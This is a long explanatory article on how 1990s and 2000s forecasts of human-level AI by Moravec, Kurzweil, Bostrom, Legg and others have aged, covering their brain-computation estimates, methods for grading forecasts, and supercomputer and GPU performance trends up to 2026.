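# Forecasts of human-level AI from the 2000s and how they have aged

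## The forecasts and how to grade them

Human-level AI, now more commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine that can do intellectually what humans can do. Around the turn of the century, a few researchers and writers predicted when it would arrive. They included Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University; Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor; Nick Bostrom, a philosopher; and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Their dates ranged from the 2020s to the middle of the century. As of October 2026, some of those dates are only a few years away, and 2025, the year Legg thought most likely, has passed.

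Most of these forecasts used the same method. The forecaster estimated the computing power of the human brain, then extended the historical fall in the price of computing to find the year when an affordable machine would match it. The forecaster then gave a reason to think the software would be ready too. Often the reason was that if programmers could not invent the right methods, they could use neuroscience to find out how the brain works and copy it. Much of the argument over these forecasts has been about the software step, which, unlike the hardware arithmetic, does not produce a date on its own.

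The forecasters also meant different things by human level, so their dates are for different events. Kurzweil used the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in written conversation. Bostrom wrote about superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Legg wrote only of "roughly human level AGI". The large surveys of AI researchers since 2016 use a still stricter standard, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

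### AI at the turn of the century

The field had a poor record of predicting dates. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. That year the statistician I. J. Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Both predictions appear in *Timeline of AI timelines*, a wiki list. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, thought the earliest published forecasts supported the impression that over-optimism was widespread in AI's first years.

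Moravec attributed the disappointment that followed to a lack of computer power. General computer power grew a hundred thousand fold between 1960 and 1990, but according to *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), the power available to an AI program stayed near 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). As computing got cheaper, AI laboratories spent less on each machine. In the 1960s a 1 MIPS machine cost a few million dollars; by 1990 a $1,000 personal computer was as fast. Moravec told the economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, that the field's money, even pooled over decades, would not have bought a serious supercomputer.

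AI made real but narrow progress in the 1990s. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A theorem prover called EQP settled a sixty-year-old conjecture in algebra after running for five weeks. Speech recognisers handled vocabularies of several thousand words, and experimental cars drove long distances on their own. Moravec saw these results as a sign that the field was recovering. Others saw little progress towards general intelligence, and Bostrom found no major breakthrough towards it when he looked back in 2005 and again in 2008. Most of the AGI researchers Legg knew in 2009 avoided the term in their papers because they feared colleagues would think they were cranks.

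Most of the field did not favour neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples. Even Bostrom (1998), who wanted to build AI from the bottom up on the model of the brain, had doubts about them. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, written in 1997, he thought that backpropagation, the standard way of training such networks, worked for a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well".

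### The dates

Moravec forecast for longer than any of the others, and he kept a record of how his views changed. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) begins in the early 1970s, when his work on computer vision convinced him that the laboratory's mainframe was hopelessly slow. His adviser John McCarthy held the orthodox view that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec put the brain at about 10^12 operations per second (ops), a million times what AI researchers had. In 1974 he reckoned that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could wire together a million of Intel's new single-chip computers in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade no such programme was in sight, and he thought instead that a supercomputer could provide that much computing power in about twenty years, given as much effort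 as the nuclear weapons laboratories put in.

In the mid-1980s, while preparing his book *Mind Children* (1988), he stopped counting on a special effort and asked when an ordinary research machine would be powerful enough. His estimate of the brain's computing power had risen to 10^13 ops, and he expected a $10,000 computer to reach that by about 2020 or 2030. For his next book, *Robot*, he raised the estimate to 10^14 ops and expected a $1,000 machine to reach it by about 2030.

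Moravec's forecast date slipped by some 45 years between 1974 and the late 1990s. Most of the slip came early, because the first two dates depended on a national project that nobody funded, though the overall change resembles the familiar pattern of a breakthrough that always recedes. Between the two books the date hardly moved, even though Moravec now required a hundred times as much computing per dollar, because prices had fallen faster than he had assumed. Less reassuringly, his estimate of the brain's computing power grew a hundredfold in 25 years.

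These are all dates for hardware. Moravec's dates for the intelligence itself were later, and readers have often confused the two. *Timeline of AI timelines* records his 1988 forecast as 2010, but in *Mind Children* he gave that date for a $10 million supercomputer with the brain's power. He expected robots that would reason far better than people, and see and move about as well, in half a century. In the 1998 paper he compared the advance of computers to a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities, with arithmetic in the lowlands and social interaction among the peaks. At the current rate the flood would cover the peaks "within another half century", or by about 2048. A year later he gave 2040 as the date for a freely moving machine with the intellectual capabilities of a human being.

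Bostrom's paper gives "the case for believing" that superintelligence would arrive in the first third of the century, that is, by 2033, but it gives no probability. Readers could reasonably take it as a prediction, so in March 2008 he added a postscript to prevent that. He wrote that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately and did not deny that one could make a case against. All things considered, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%.

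*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) is less guarded. Kurzweil expects computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s and the singularity to come in 2045. By the singularity he means a profound and disruptive transformation of human capability as people merge with their machines. According to *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, he expected the computing hardware made each year to equal all living human brains in the early 2030s and to exceed them a billionfold by the mid-2040s, and he placed the singularity at the second point. AI Impacts could not see why the first would not already be disruptive enough. Kurzweil has not changed either date. He repeated both to Galeon and Reedy (2017), in *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, and his latest book keeps 2045, according to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving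 Ray Kurzweil Right*.

For ten years, Legg had predicted that human-level AGI would arrive in 2025. In Legg (2009), *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, a blog post from the end of that year, he tried to be more precise by giving a probability distribution. Its mode, the most likely date, was about 2025. Its mean, the probability-weighted average, was 2028, because he also gave some weight to the 2030s. He was 90% confident that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036.

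Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularized the word "singularity", gave an earlier date than any of these. *How's that Singularity coming along?* (2006) quotes his 1993 claim that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. The latest date came from Alan Winfield, a British roboticist, who in 2006 expected nothing of the kind before 2135.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Date | Probability | What was to arrive |
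|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, *Mind Children* | 1988 | About 2038 | None given | Robots that reason far better than people and match their senses and movement |
| Vinge | 1993 | By 2023 | None given | The technological means to create superhuman intelligence |
| Bostrom | 1997 | By 2033 | None given ("the case for") | Superintelligence |
| Moravec | 1998 | By about 2048 | None given | Machines that interact as intelligently as any human on any subject |
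| Moravec | 1999 | 2040 | None given | A freely moving machine with human intellectual capabilities |
| Moravec | 2004, looking back | About 2030 | None given | Hardware only: the brain's computing power for $1,000 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | By the end of 2029 | None given | A computer that passes the Turing test |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2045 | None given | The singularity |
| Winfield | 2006 | Not before 2135 | None given | Human-level AI |
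| Bostrom | 2008 | By 2033 | Under 50% | Superintelligence |
| Legg | 2009 | Mode 2025, mean 2028 | 90% for 2018 to 2036 | "Roughly human level AGI" |

Experts' dates ranged from the 2020s to the next century and beyond. The middle of that range was roughly the middle of the century, which people sometimes remember as what experts of the time expected, and a survey at an Oxford conference in January 2011 produced a median of 2050. Moravec reported that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at talk of a few decades and offered "a few centuries" instead. The sceptics had different reasons. Winfield later argued that even a suitable machine might not have time to develop an adult's intelligence by 2029, and that no large coordinated project was working on the problem. The blog post *another prediction for human level ai* (2009) quoted Legg's forecast and criticised his whole outlook, arguing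 that the hunt for algorithms was one reason researchers had taken so long to understand intelligence.

### Grading a forecast before its date

Kurzweil forecast human-level AI for 2029 and Moravec for 2040. Neither year has come, so nobody can simply mark these forecasts right or wrong yet, but readers can grade them on four other things.

The easiest predictions to grade are those whose dates have passed, and long-range forecasts tend to include some short-range ones. Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach the low estimate of the brain's power, 10^14 ops, between 2004 and 2008, and in October 2005 he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed it. He also offered "a wild guess" that by 2012 neuroscience would have uncovered enough of the brain's basic principles for programmers to use them. Kurzweil predicted effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and, by about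 the same time, a detailed understanding of every region of the brain. Legg thought that within ten years machine-learning models would be powerful enough to do the job of the cortex in an AGI. Moravec said in 1999 that by 2010 there would be human-sized robots, as intelligent as a lizard, that could dust a house and take out the garbage. Nobody was selling one in 2010. Claims like these are more useful than the headline dates because they are specific, but they don't all deserve equal weight. A correct forecast about supercomputers is little evidence of whether anyone will know how to program them.

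Forecasts can also be graded by checking their premises. Moravec's main premise was that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster computers. Hanson objected that Moravec's best examples were chess, vision and speech, fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they thought computing power limited progress there. They had chosen fields they thought were limited by knowledge, meaning how much a program had been told, and Hanson saw no particular reason to expect faster hardware to speed those fields up. He also asked whose computer mattered. If it was the median researcher's, Moravec's premise would imply that a funder could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it was the fastest machine available to any AI researcher, Moravec still had to show how fast that machine was between 1960 and 1990.

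Moravec replied with a small model. In it, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations, whose power doubles each year at the same price, reach human-level AI in year 20. If the funder keeps only ten researchers and spends the savings on their computers, the hardware is ready in year 14. Moravec did not believe that ten people could do the necessary trial and error in that time. But as Hanson pointed out, the model does not include how many trials the job takes or how quickly a given number of people can run them, and both are needed to predict when the software will be ready. Kurzweil also dated the hardware, and AI Impacts found the same gap in his argument. He says that understanding of the brain grows exponentially, but never converts this into years or compares it with the growth of hardware.

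If a forecaster gave probabilities, we can measure how much of the probability fell on years that have already passed without human-level AI. Suppose one forecaster gave a 30% chance of arrival before 2027 and another gave 5%. If 2027 comes without it, the first forecast is not refuted, but the second has done better by an amount we can calculate. This method needs a probability distribution, which is why Legg's post is so useful and bare dates are hard to score. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 loses nothing under this test until the end of that year, when it fails completely if human-level AI has not arrived. Bostrom's "less than 50%" can never score very badly or very well.

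The last check is whether the outcome came about for the reason the forecaster gave. A date can come out right by luck, or for reasons the forecaster never considered. The essay *AI prediction case study 2* finds that Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked the claims of early AI researchers in the 1960s, was often right, and for the right reasons, since he understood how much trouble ambiguity would give computers. It also finds that he went too far when he suggested that digital machines were near their limit. For the forecasts here, the check is how much neuroscience contributed. If a machine passes Kurzweil's test in 2029 and its designers took little from neuroscience, he will have the year right but half the argument wrong. Legg's forecast would hold up better, because he wrote that neuroscientists studying the cortex would be of little use to AGI for at least five years, and that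 the missing piece would come from machine learning.

### Legg's distribution, worked through

Legg gave a mode, a mean and a range, from which a reader can rebuild an approximate curve. A log-normal curve is a natural choice because it has a single peak, a long tail towards later dates, and no probability before the starting date. His mode is 15 years from the start of 2010, and his mean is 18.

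Two numbers, μ and σ, fix a log-normal curve. Its mode is e^(μ − σ²), its median is e^μ and its mean is e^(μ + σ²/2). Dividing the mean by the mode gets rid of μ:

18 / 15 = e^(1.5σ²), so σ² ≈ 0.122 and σ ≈ 0.35.

Then μ is the logarithm of 15 plus 0.122, or about 2.83, and the median is e^2.83, just under 17 years. Legg's cumulative probability therefore reaches 50% near the end of 2026, and it had reached about 49% by early October 2026.

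The fit is approximate. Its 90% range runs from about 2019 to 2040, whereas Legg's ran from 2018 to 2036, so his real curve had a shorter tail. If Legg meant the middle of 2025, the median moves to the middle of 2027 and the share used up drops to about 45%. Neither difference changes the general picture, since the median of a curve skewed this way usually falls between the mode and the mean.

Legg's curve gave about a 51% chance that human-level AI would not arrive by October 2026, while Winfield's forecast gave 100%. If it has not arrived, that is mild evidence for Winfield's forecast, and someone who initially trusted the two equally would now favour his by about two to one. Someone who still held Legg's curve would now give human-level AI an even chance of arriving by about 2031.

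Legg's 90% range was a bolder claim than the peak of his forecast. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that nobody should be 90% sure of an 18-year window without a good account of why equally capable people disagreed. He named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, as one who disagreed very strongly. Legg answered that few people followed neuroscience, AGI and the growth of computing all at once, and that those he had asked roughly agreed with him, though he granted that they were probably a biased sample. If he split the remaining 10% evenly, he left only 5% for everything after 2036. His forecast would do worst if human-level AI arrived after that date, which is still ten years away.

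Grading these forecasts requires being able to tell whether human-level AI has arrived. Legg predicted in the same post that sceptics would deny its arrival when it came. He has since defined his terms more precisely. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, which covers the whole range of human cognition, three to six years later. He gives minimal AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028, which is within about two years of the median that his 2009 figures imply.

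## How much computing the brain needs, and when machines would have it

The forecasters estimated the brain's computing power in two main ways. Moravec took a piece of nervous tissue whose job a computer could already do, worked out how much computing power the job needed, and scaled up to the whole brain. Bostrom counted the signals passing between neurons and allowed a few operations for each. Moravec's method gives about 10^14 operations per second and Bostrom's about 10^17. That thousandfold gap equals ten doublings, so if computers double in power every 12 to 18 months, it moves the forecast date by 10 to 15 years.

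### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. A million nerve fibres leave it for the brain. Each fibre signals differences in light across one patch of the image, or changes there over time, so Moravec credited the retina with a million edge or motion detections per image, at about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection. That gives

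1,000,000 detections × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec took the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying an estimate of 10^9 instructions per second for the retina by 100,000 gives 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS, for the brain.

Moravec found support for this figure in chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each. That made Deep Blue equivalent, at chess, to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain could play chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. This support is weak, because nobody had measured how efficiently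 a grandmaster's brain plays chess, and a fraction ten times larger or smaller would have sounded about as plausible.

The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, commenting alongside Hanson in 1998, doubted that the retina could represent the rest of the brain, because the retina is flat, highly optimised and rather uniform, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He also objected to scaling by volume, since by his count the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be 10 to 100 times too small, though a smaller scaling factor would make it too large. His separate estimate for the cortex was higher than Moravec's figure, at 10^16 operations per second. He reached it by grouping the cortex's neurons into about 10^8 columns joined by 10^14 links, with 100 signals a second on each link.

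Moravec replied that volume was the better guide. Evolution can build two small neurons or one large one with the same tissue and energy, so he expected it to get the most computation out of each unit of volume, whatever the number of cells. He granted that the retina was atypical and that the error could go either way. The retina might do unusually much computation for its volume because vision matters so much to survival, or unusually little because it has to be thin and transparent.

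An estimate of 10^14 instructions per second allows 1,000 for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons. Moravec accepted that this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron. His figure was for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons accomplish together. Nobody can write those programs without knowing what the groups do, so this lowest estimate of the hardware assumes a good deal of progress on the software. Bostrom wrote that unless researchers could build such modules without first building a whole brain, the saving in computing power would become available only after human-level AI already existed.

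### Counting signals at the synapses

Bostrom's own calculation avoids that assumption by paying for every neuron separately. Neurons connect at synapses, and he multiplied the number of neurons by the synapses on each, the signals each synapse carries in a second, and the information in each signal:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10^17.

He rounded this to 10^17 ops and treated it as a rough upper bound. He thought the true value might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together before a signal stands out from the noise. He considered tracking the timing of signals to the millisecond, which would multiply the figure by ten and delay the date by three to five years. He left this out because his other inputs were probably too high already.

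The firing rate was certainly one of them. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, put the average at 0.1 to 1 signal per second in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). With that rate in place of 100, Bostrom's formula gives between 2.5 × 10^14 and 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, and most of his disagreement with Moravec disappears. The agreement may be partly luck, since Bostrom also assumed, without any particular reason, that a computer could process each bit in one operation.

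### From 10^13 to 10^25

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil estimates that reproducing the function of every brain region would take 10^16 calculations per second, and he bases his dates on that figure. He estimates that capturing the important nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection would take 10^19, assuming 10^11 neurons, 1,000 connections per neuron, 100 transactions per second per connection and 1,000 calculations per transaction.

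Bostrom reached a similar number in his 2005 postscript from Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate a column of 10,000 cortical neurons in detail. The simulation was to run in real time on a computer performing 2.28 × 10^13 operations per second, and Bostrom calculated that the entire brain would need about 2 × 10^19. He thought that if the project succeeded, it would provide hard evidence of an upper bound on the computing required. His figure implies about 900,000 columns, or 9 billion neurons, less than a tenth of the 10^11 in his 1997 calculation. With all 10^11, the total would be about 2 × 10^20.

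Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and gave his estimates in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second. He gave most weight to a more careful version of Bostrom's method. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and the lower firing rates he assumes, between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses each second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal, plus 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron to compute whether it fires. This gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which plausibly also covers various models of how the brain learns.

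Carlsmith also repeated Moravec's retina calculation. Moravec's figure of 10^9 for the retina covers only the detection of edges and motion, but the retina also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately use about 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. The scaling factor from retina to brain is between a thousand and a million, depending on whether one scales by volume, neurons, synapses or energy. Scaling up Moravec's figure therefore gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain, and scaling up the neural networks' figures gives 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith treated the higher range as only weak evidence, since the networks may use far more arithmetic than the retina's work requires.

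Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, suggests an upper limit. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and an idealised computer using that much power could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. But this limit applies to computers, and the brain may not compute in a way that resembles their arithmetic. Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s was enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, and he put the chance that more than 10^21 was needed at under 10%.

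| Estimate | What it covers | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina scaled up by volume | 10^14 |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Signals between cortical columns | 10^16 |
| Bostrom, 1997 | Every signal at every synapse | 10^17 (2.5 × 10^17 before rounding) |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Function of every brain region | 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection | 10^19 |
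| Bostrom, 2005 | The whole brain at Blue Brain's level of detail | 2 × 10^19 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Emulation, at the levels of detail workshop participants favoured | 10^18 to 10^25 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Signalling and learning, simplified | 10^13 to 10^17 |

Better data has narrowed the estimates for some inputs, such as the firing rate, but the overall range is still wide because researchers mainly disagree about what a model of the brain can leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, which Carlsmith quotes, range from 10^15 for a simple network model to 10^43 for the random behaviour of single molecules. Choosing how much detail to include requires knowing which details affect what the brain can do, and neuroscientists cannot yet reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers put the requirement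 at about 10^21 and concluded that it was out of reach this century. *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near*, a reply, argues that how much computing brain-like algorithms need is still an open question.

The estimates also measure different things. Carlsmith compares his task to working out how many bricks a bridge needs when the only existing bridge is made of steel. One might show that 100,000 bricks are enough without learning the smallest number that would do, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "equals". Estimates based on a detailed simulation of the brain give an amount of computing that would be enough. Forecasters needed something closer to the minimum, because whoever builds human-level AI will have no reason to pay for more.

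### When supercomputers got there

Bostrom turned his estimates into dates by counting doublings from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Reaching his lower estimate of 10^14 takes about 6.1 doublings, and reaching his upper estimate of 2.5 × 10^17 takes about 17.3. With a doubling time of 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between about 2004 and 2007 and the upper one between about 2015 and 2024. Bostrom gave the same dates, except that he ended the first range in 2008. He expected AI researchers to have machines of that power up to ten years after the best supercomputers did.

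Supercomputers reached both of Bostrom's figures within the ranges of dates he gave. Blue Gene/L passed the lower figure in 2005. By September 2020, near the middle of the range for the upper figure, Japan's Fugaku was well past it, performing about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s at a cost of about $1 billion, according to Carlsmith. Moravec had also expected the largest supercomputers to be more than powerful enough within a decade of 1998, and by his estimate of the brain's computing power, they were.

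Bostrom's success with the upper figure is surprising because he wrote in the same paper that Moore's law probably had little predictive power more than fifteen years ahead, or after about 2012. His dates for 10^17 all fall after that, so he was extrapolating the trend through years in which he did not trust it.

Legg was a little too optimistic about supercomputer speeds. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he extended the trend to about 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020, but Fugaku, the fastest machine that year, reached 40% of that. In 2022, Frontier became the first machine on the TOP500 list to pass 10^18 FLOP/s. The list ranks supercomputers by how quickly they solve a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. An error of two years over a decade is small, and Legg was much closer than the people he was answering, who had told him in 2000 that exponential growth could not last another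 ten years.

His next forecast, 10^20 before 2030, is in more trouble. TOP500 (2026) put a new Chinese machine, LineShine, in first place in June 2026 with 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s. To reach 10^20 by the end of 2029, the record would have to double every seven or eight months. It has been doubling much more slowly than that, as the interval between successive record figures makes clear:

| Period | Speed at start and end | Average doubling time |
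|---|---|---|
| December 1997 to October 2005 | 1.5 × 10^12 to 2.6 × 10^14 | About 13 months |
| October 2005 to September 2020 | 2.6 × 10^14 to 4 × 10^17 | About 17 months |
| September 2020 to June 2026 | 4 × 10^17 to 2.2 × 10^18 | About 28 months |

These averages are rough because they depend on when particular machines came into service, but the slowdown is too large for that to explain all of it. At the latest pace, the record would reach 10^20 around 2039.

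Scientific supercomputers are no longer the largest computers, however, and most AI no longer uses 64-bit arithmetic. It uses lower precision, storing each number with fewer digits, which lets chips do many more operations per second. El Capitan, the American machine that LineShine displaced, reaches 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic, but ScienceBlog's *El Capitan Supercomputer Dominates Three Global Rankings* reports 16.7 × 10^18 in mixed precision, where much of the work uses shorter numbers. LineShine gains only 3.6-fold from the same change, to about 8 × 10^18, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026). LineShine is therefore faster in 64-bit arithmetic, and El Capitan is faster in mixed precision.

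The gap is much larger for the computers that AI companies use. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that the 96 large AI data centres it tracks held the equivalent of 15.8 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, in November 2026. The two largest sites held about 2.1 million between them. Nvidia rates an H100 at about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so each of these two sites has a theoretical peak of about 10^21 FLOP/s, ten times Legg's figure for 2030. Legg was forecasting a benchmark score in 64-bit arithmetic, so this doesn't count as a correct forecast, but anyone who used his figure to judge how much computing AI would have by 2030 would have guessed too low.

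A single H100 also has about as much computing power, at 16 bits, as Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match a brain.

### The $1,000 brain

Moravec and Kurzweil focused more on cheap machines than on supercomputers. Moravec argued that nobody would waste a machine costing tens of millions of dollars on work any human could do, so human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. In 1998, AI programs typically ran on about 500 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS from there takes 17.6 doublings, which would finish around 2016 at one doubling a year or around 2024 at one every 18 months. Moravec expected home computers to reach that level before 2030.

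Kurzweil's standard was a hundred times higher, and his dates were earlier. He expected 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 "by around 2020" in a Forbes article excerpted in The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005), on the strength of the semiconductor industry's projections, and "around the year 2023" in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. The second date comes from a formula. Kurzweil assumes that the power of computers is proportional to knowledge of how to build them, and that this knowledge grows in proportion to the power available. Together the two assumptions produce exponential growth. He then lets the money spent on computing grow exponentially too, so that the rate of growth itself rises. The curve he fits to twentieth-century machines is

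log₁₀ S = 6.00 × (20.40 / 6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00,

where S is calculations per second for $1,000. For 2023 it gives 10^16. For 2025 it gives 5 × 10^16, with a doubling time of under eleven months. The weak point is the first assumption, which rules out diminishing returns: each addition to knowledge has to keep buying as much extra computing as the one before. Kurzweil considered this conservative. Legg saw some evidence for the accelerating curve in 2009 but doubted that it would last much longer.

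Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card launched in January 2025 at a list price of $999, makes a convenient comparison. Its theoretical peak depends heavily on precision:

| Precision | Operations per second | Against Moravec's 10^14 | Against Kurzweil's 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 9 × 10^11 | Over 100 times too slow | Over 10,000 times too slow |
| 32-bit | 5.6 × 10^13 | About half | 180 times too slow |
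| 16-bit | 1.1 × 10^14 | Reached | 90 times too slow |
| 4-bit | 9 × 10^14 | Nine times over | 11 times too slow |

Neither forecaster specified a precision. Low precision seems fair to both, since AI programs commonly use 16 bits or fewer and the brain estimates don't assume precise signals. Moravec allowed one byte (8 bits) of memory per synapse, and Bostrom allowed 5 bits per signal. At low precision, Moravec's forecast came true in the decade he named. It would probably hold at 32 bits as well, since 100 million MIPS is only about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s under the empirical conversion that Grace (2015) used for AI Impacts. Kurzweil's forecast failed at every precision in the table. At 16 bits, the card's performance is what his curve gives for about 2017.

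The comparison is imperfect because a card is not a whole computer and few programs keep one running at its peak. Memory is a more serious problem. Both Moravec and Bostrom expected it to grow along with speed, because computers had always had roughly one byte of memory for each operation per second. That ratio no longer holds. Moravec estimated that a brain needs 10^14 bytes, or 100 terabytes, which is about 6,000 times the 16 gigabytes on an RTX 5080. By his estimates, the $1,000 machine has enough speed to match a brain but far too little memory.

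Kurzweil went further in Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, where he expected the average personal computer to equal 1,000 brains by 2029. By his standard that is 10^19 calculations per second, some 90,000 times the speed of the card at 16 bits. He also forecast that a year's output of hardware in the early 2030s would match all living human brains, which he put at 10^26 calculations per second. That forecast looks closer to the mark. Epoch AI's 15.8 million H100-equivalents come to about 1.6 × 10^22, and the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year as of February 2026. If the total kept growing at that rate, it would reach 10^26 in nine or ten years. The calculation is crude, and such growth may well not continue, but it puts Kurzweil only a few years out on the total. His error on the price was large, but companies have made up for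 much of it by spending far more on computing than they used to.

### What the extrapolations missed

In 1997, Bostrom stated Moore's law as a doubling of processor speed every eighteen months. Individual processors stopped improving at that rate in the 2000s, when clock speeds stalled. LineShine runs at 1.55 GHz, a speed desktop computers had reached by 2001. Its computing power comes from 13.8 million processor cores, each completing about 100 arithmetic operations per clock cycle.

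Legg explained the reason in the comments under *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*. The energy a processor uses rises with roughly the square of its clock frequency. A core running ten times slower therefore uses a hundredth of the energy, and a hundred such cores do ten times the original's work for the same energy. This helps only if the work can be split into many small pieces that run at the same time. Graphics cards are built for such work, and Legg pointed out that the brain is too, since its neurons fire at hundreds of hertz at most. He also cited a paper in which graphics cards sped up the training of large neural networks about a hundredfold.

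Bostrom had corrected himself early. In August 2000 he noted that IBM's next machine would get its speed from parallelism, and proposed reading Moore's law as a statement about how much computing a fixed sum of money, say $100 million, buys. Moravec was more sceptical of unusual hardware. He told Hanson that he had spent a sabbatical in 1992 trying to get his robot program to run well on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, while his desktop workstation already gave him 20. Dan Clemmensen, a computer engineer in the same discussion, argued that specialised chips might still be useful for AI. Moravec agreed that graphics chips, which later became the main hardware for AI, were a strong example of useful specialised hardware, but he noted that the example came from outside AI and that even there the advantage might be fleeting.

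The more exotic replacements for the transistor did not arrive. Moravec expected chips to include a growing number of quantum interference devices by about 2008, but chipmakers kept shrinking ordinary silicon circuits. They eventually did so with extreme ultraviolet light, one of the options Bostrom listed in 1997. Moravec was right that the industry would get past the limits that worried engineers in 1996, but wrong about the pace. Grace reports that by 2009 he had noticed that costs were falling more slowly, and now expected the gap to close in another 20 or 30 years, around 2029 to 2039. Grace saw no sign of a slowdown in 2015 and thought recent prices fitted his original curve.

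At a fixed precision, though, progress has slowed. Legg reported in 2009 that a PC with two high-end graphics cards reached about 10^13 FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. Two RTX 5080s would reach about 1.1 × 10^14, and two of the more expensive RTX 5090s about twice that. Performance rose ten- to twentyfold in fifteen years. The yearly doubling that Moravec saw in the late 1990s would have raised it more than 30,000-fold. Lower precision made up part of the difference for AI, and none of the forecasters had counted on it.

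Bostrom's forecast for supercomputers came true when it did partly because governments were willing to pay more for them. In 1998 the US government ordered a supercomputer that would perform 10^13 operations per second for $85 million. Fugaku was 40,000 times faster and cost about twelve times as much, so computing per dollar had improved about 3,400-fold. On Bostrom's revised measure, $100 million bought about 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s at Fugaku's price, still short of his upper figure for the brain.

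### Whether AI keeps pace with its computers

These estimates help forecast AI only if faster computers lead to better AI, as Moravec assumed. He first answered Hanson's point about firing researchers to pay for hardware with a practical objection. He said that confiscating the equipment of 99% of AI sites and giving it to the rest would have made each remaining site's computer a hundred times more powerful, equivalent to about seven years of progress, but the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that by Moravec's logic the plan would speed up progress even after the cut.

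Moravec then made a more defensible claim, conceding that other bottlenecks would appear in an extreme case, such as giving a few researchers 10^14 ops overnight, but maintaining that "under current circumstances" computer power was the pacing factor. He thought the other work was manageable because evolution had produced natural intelligence in at most about 10^18 survival experiments, failures included. Engineers had already repeated much of that progress, so he assumed a feasible amount of trial and error would do the rest. This is weak support for a date, because an upper limit of 10^18 experiments is no use to a planner and Moravec had no figure for how many of them engineers could skip.

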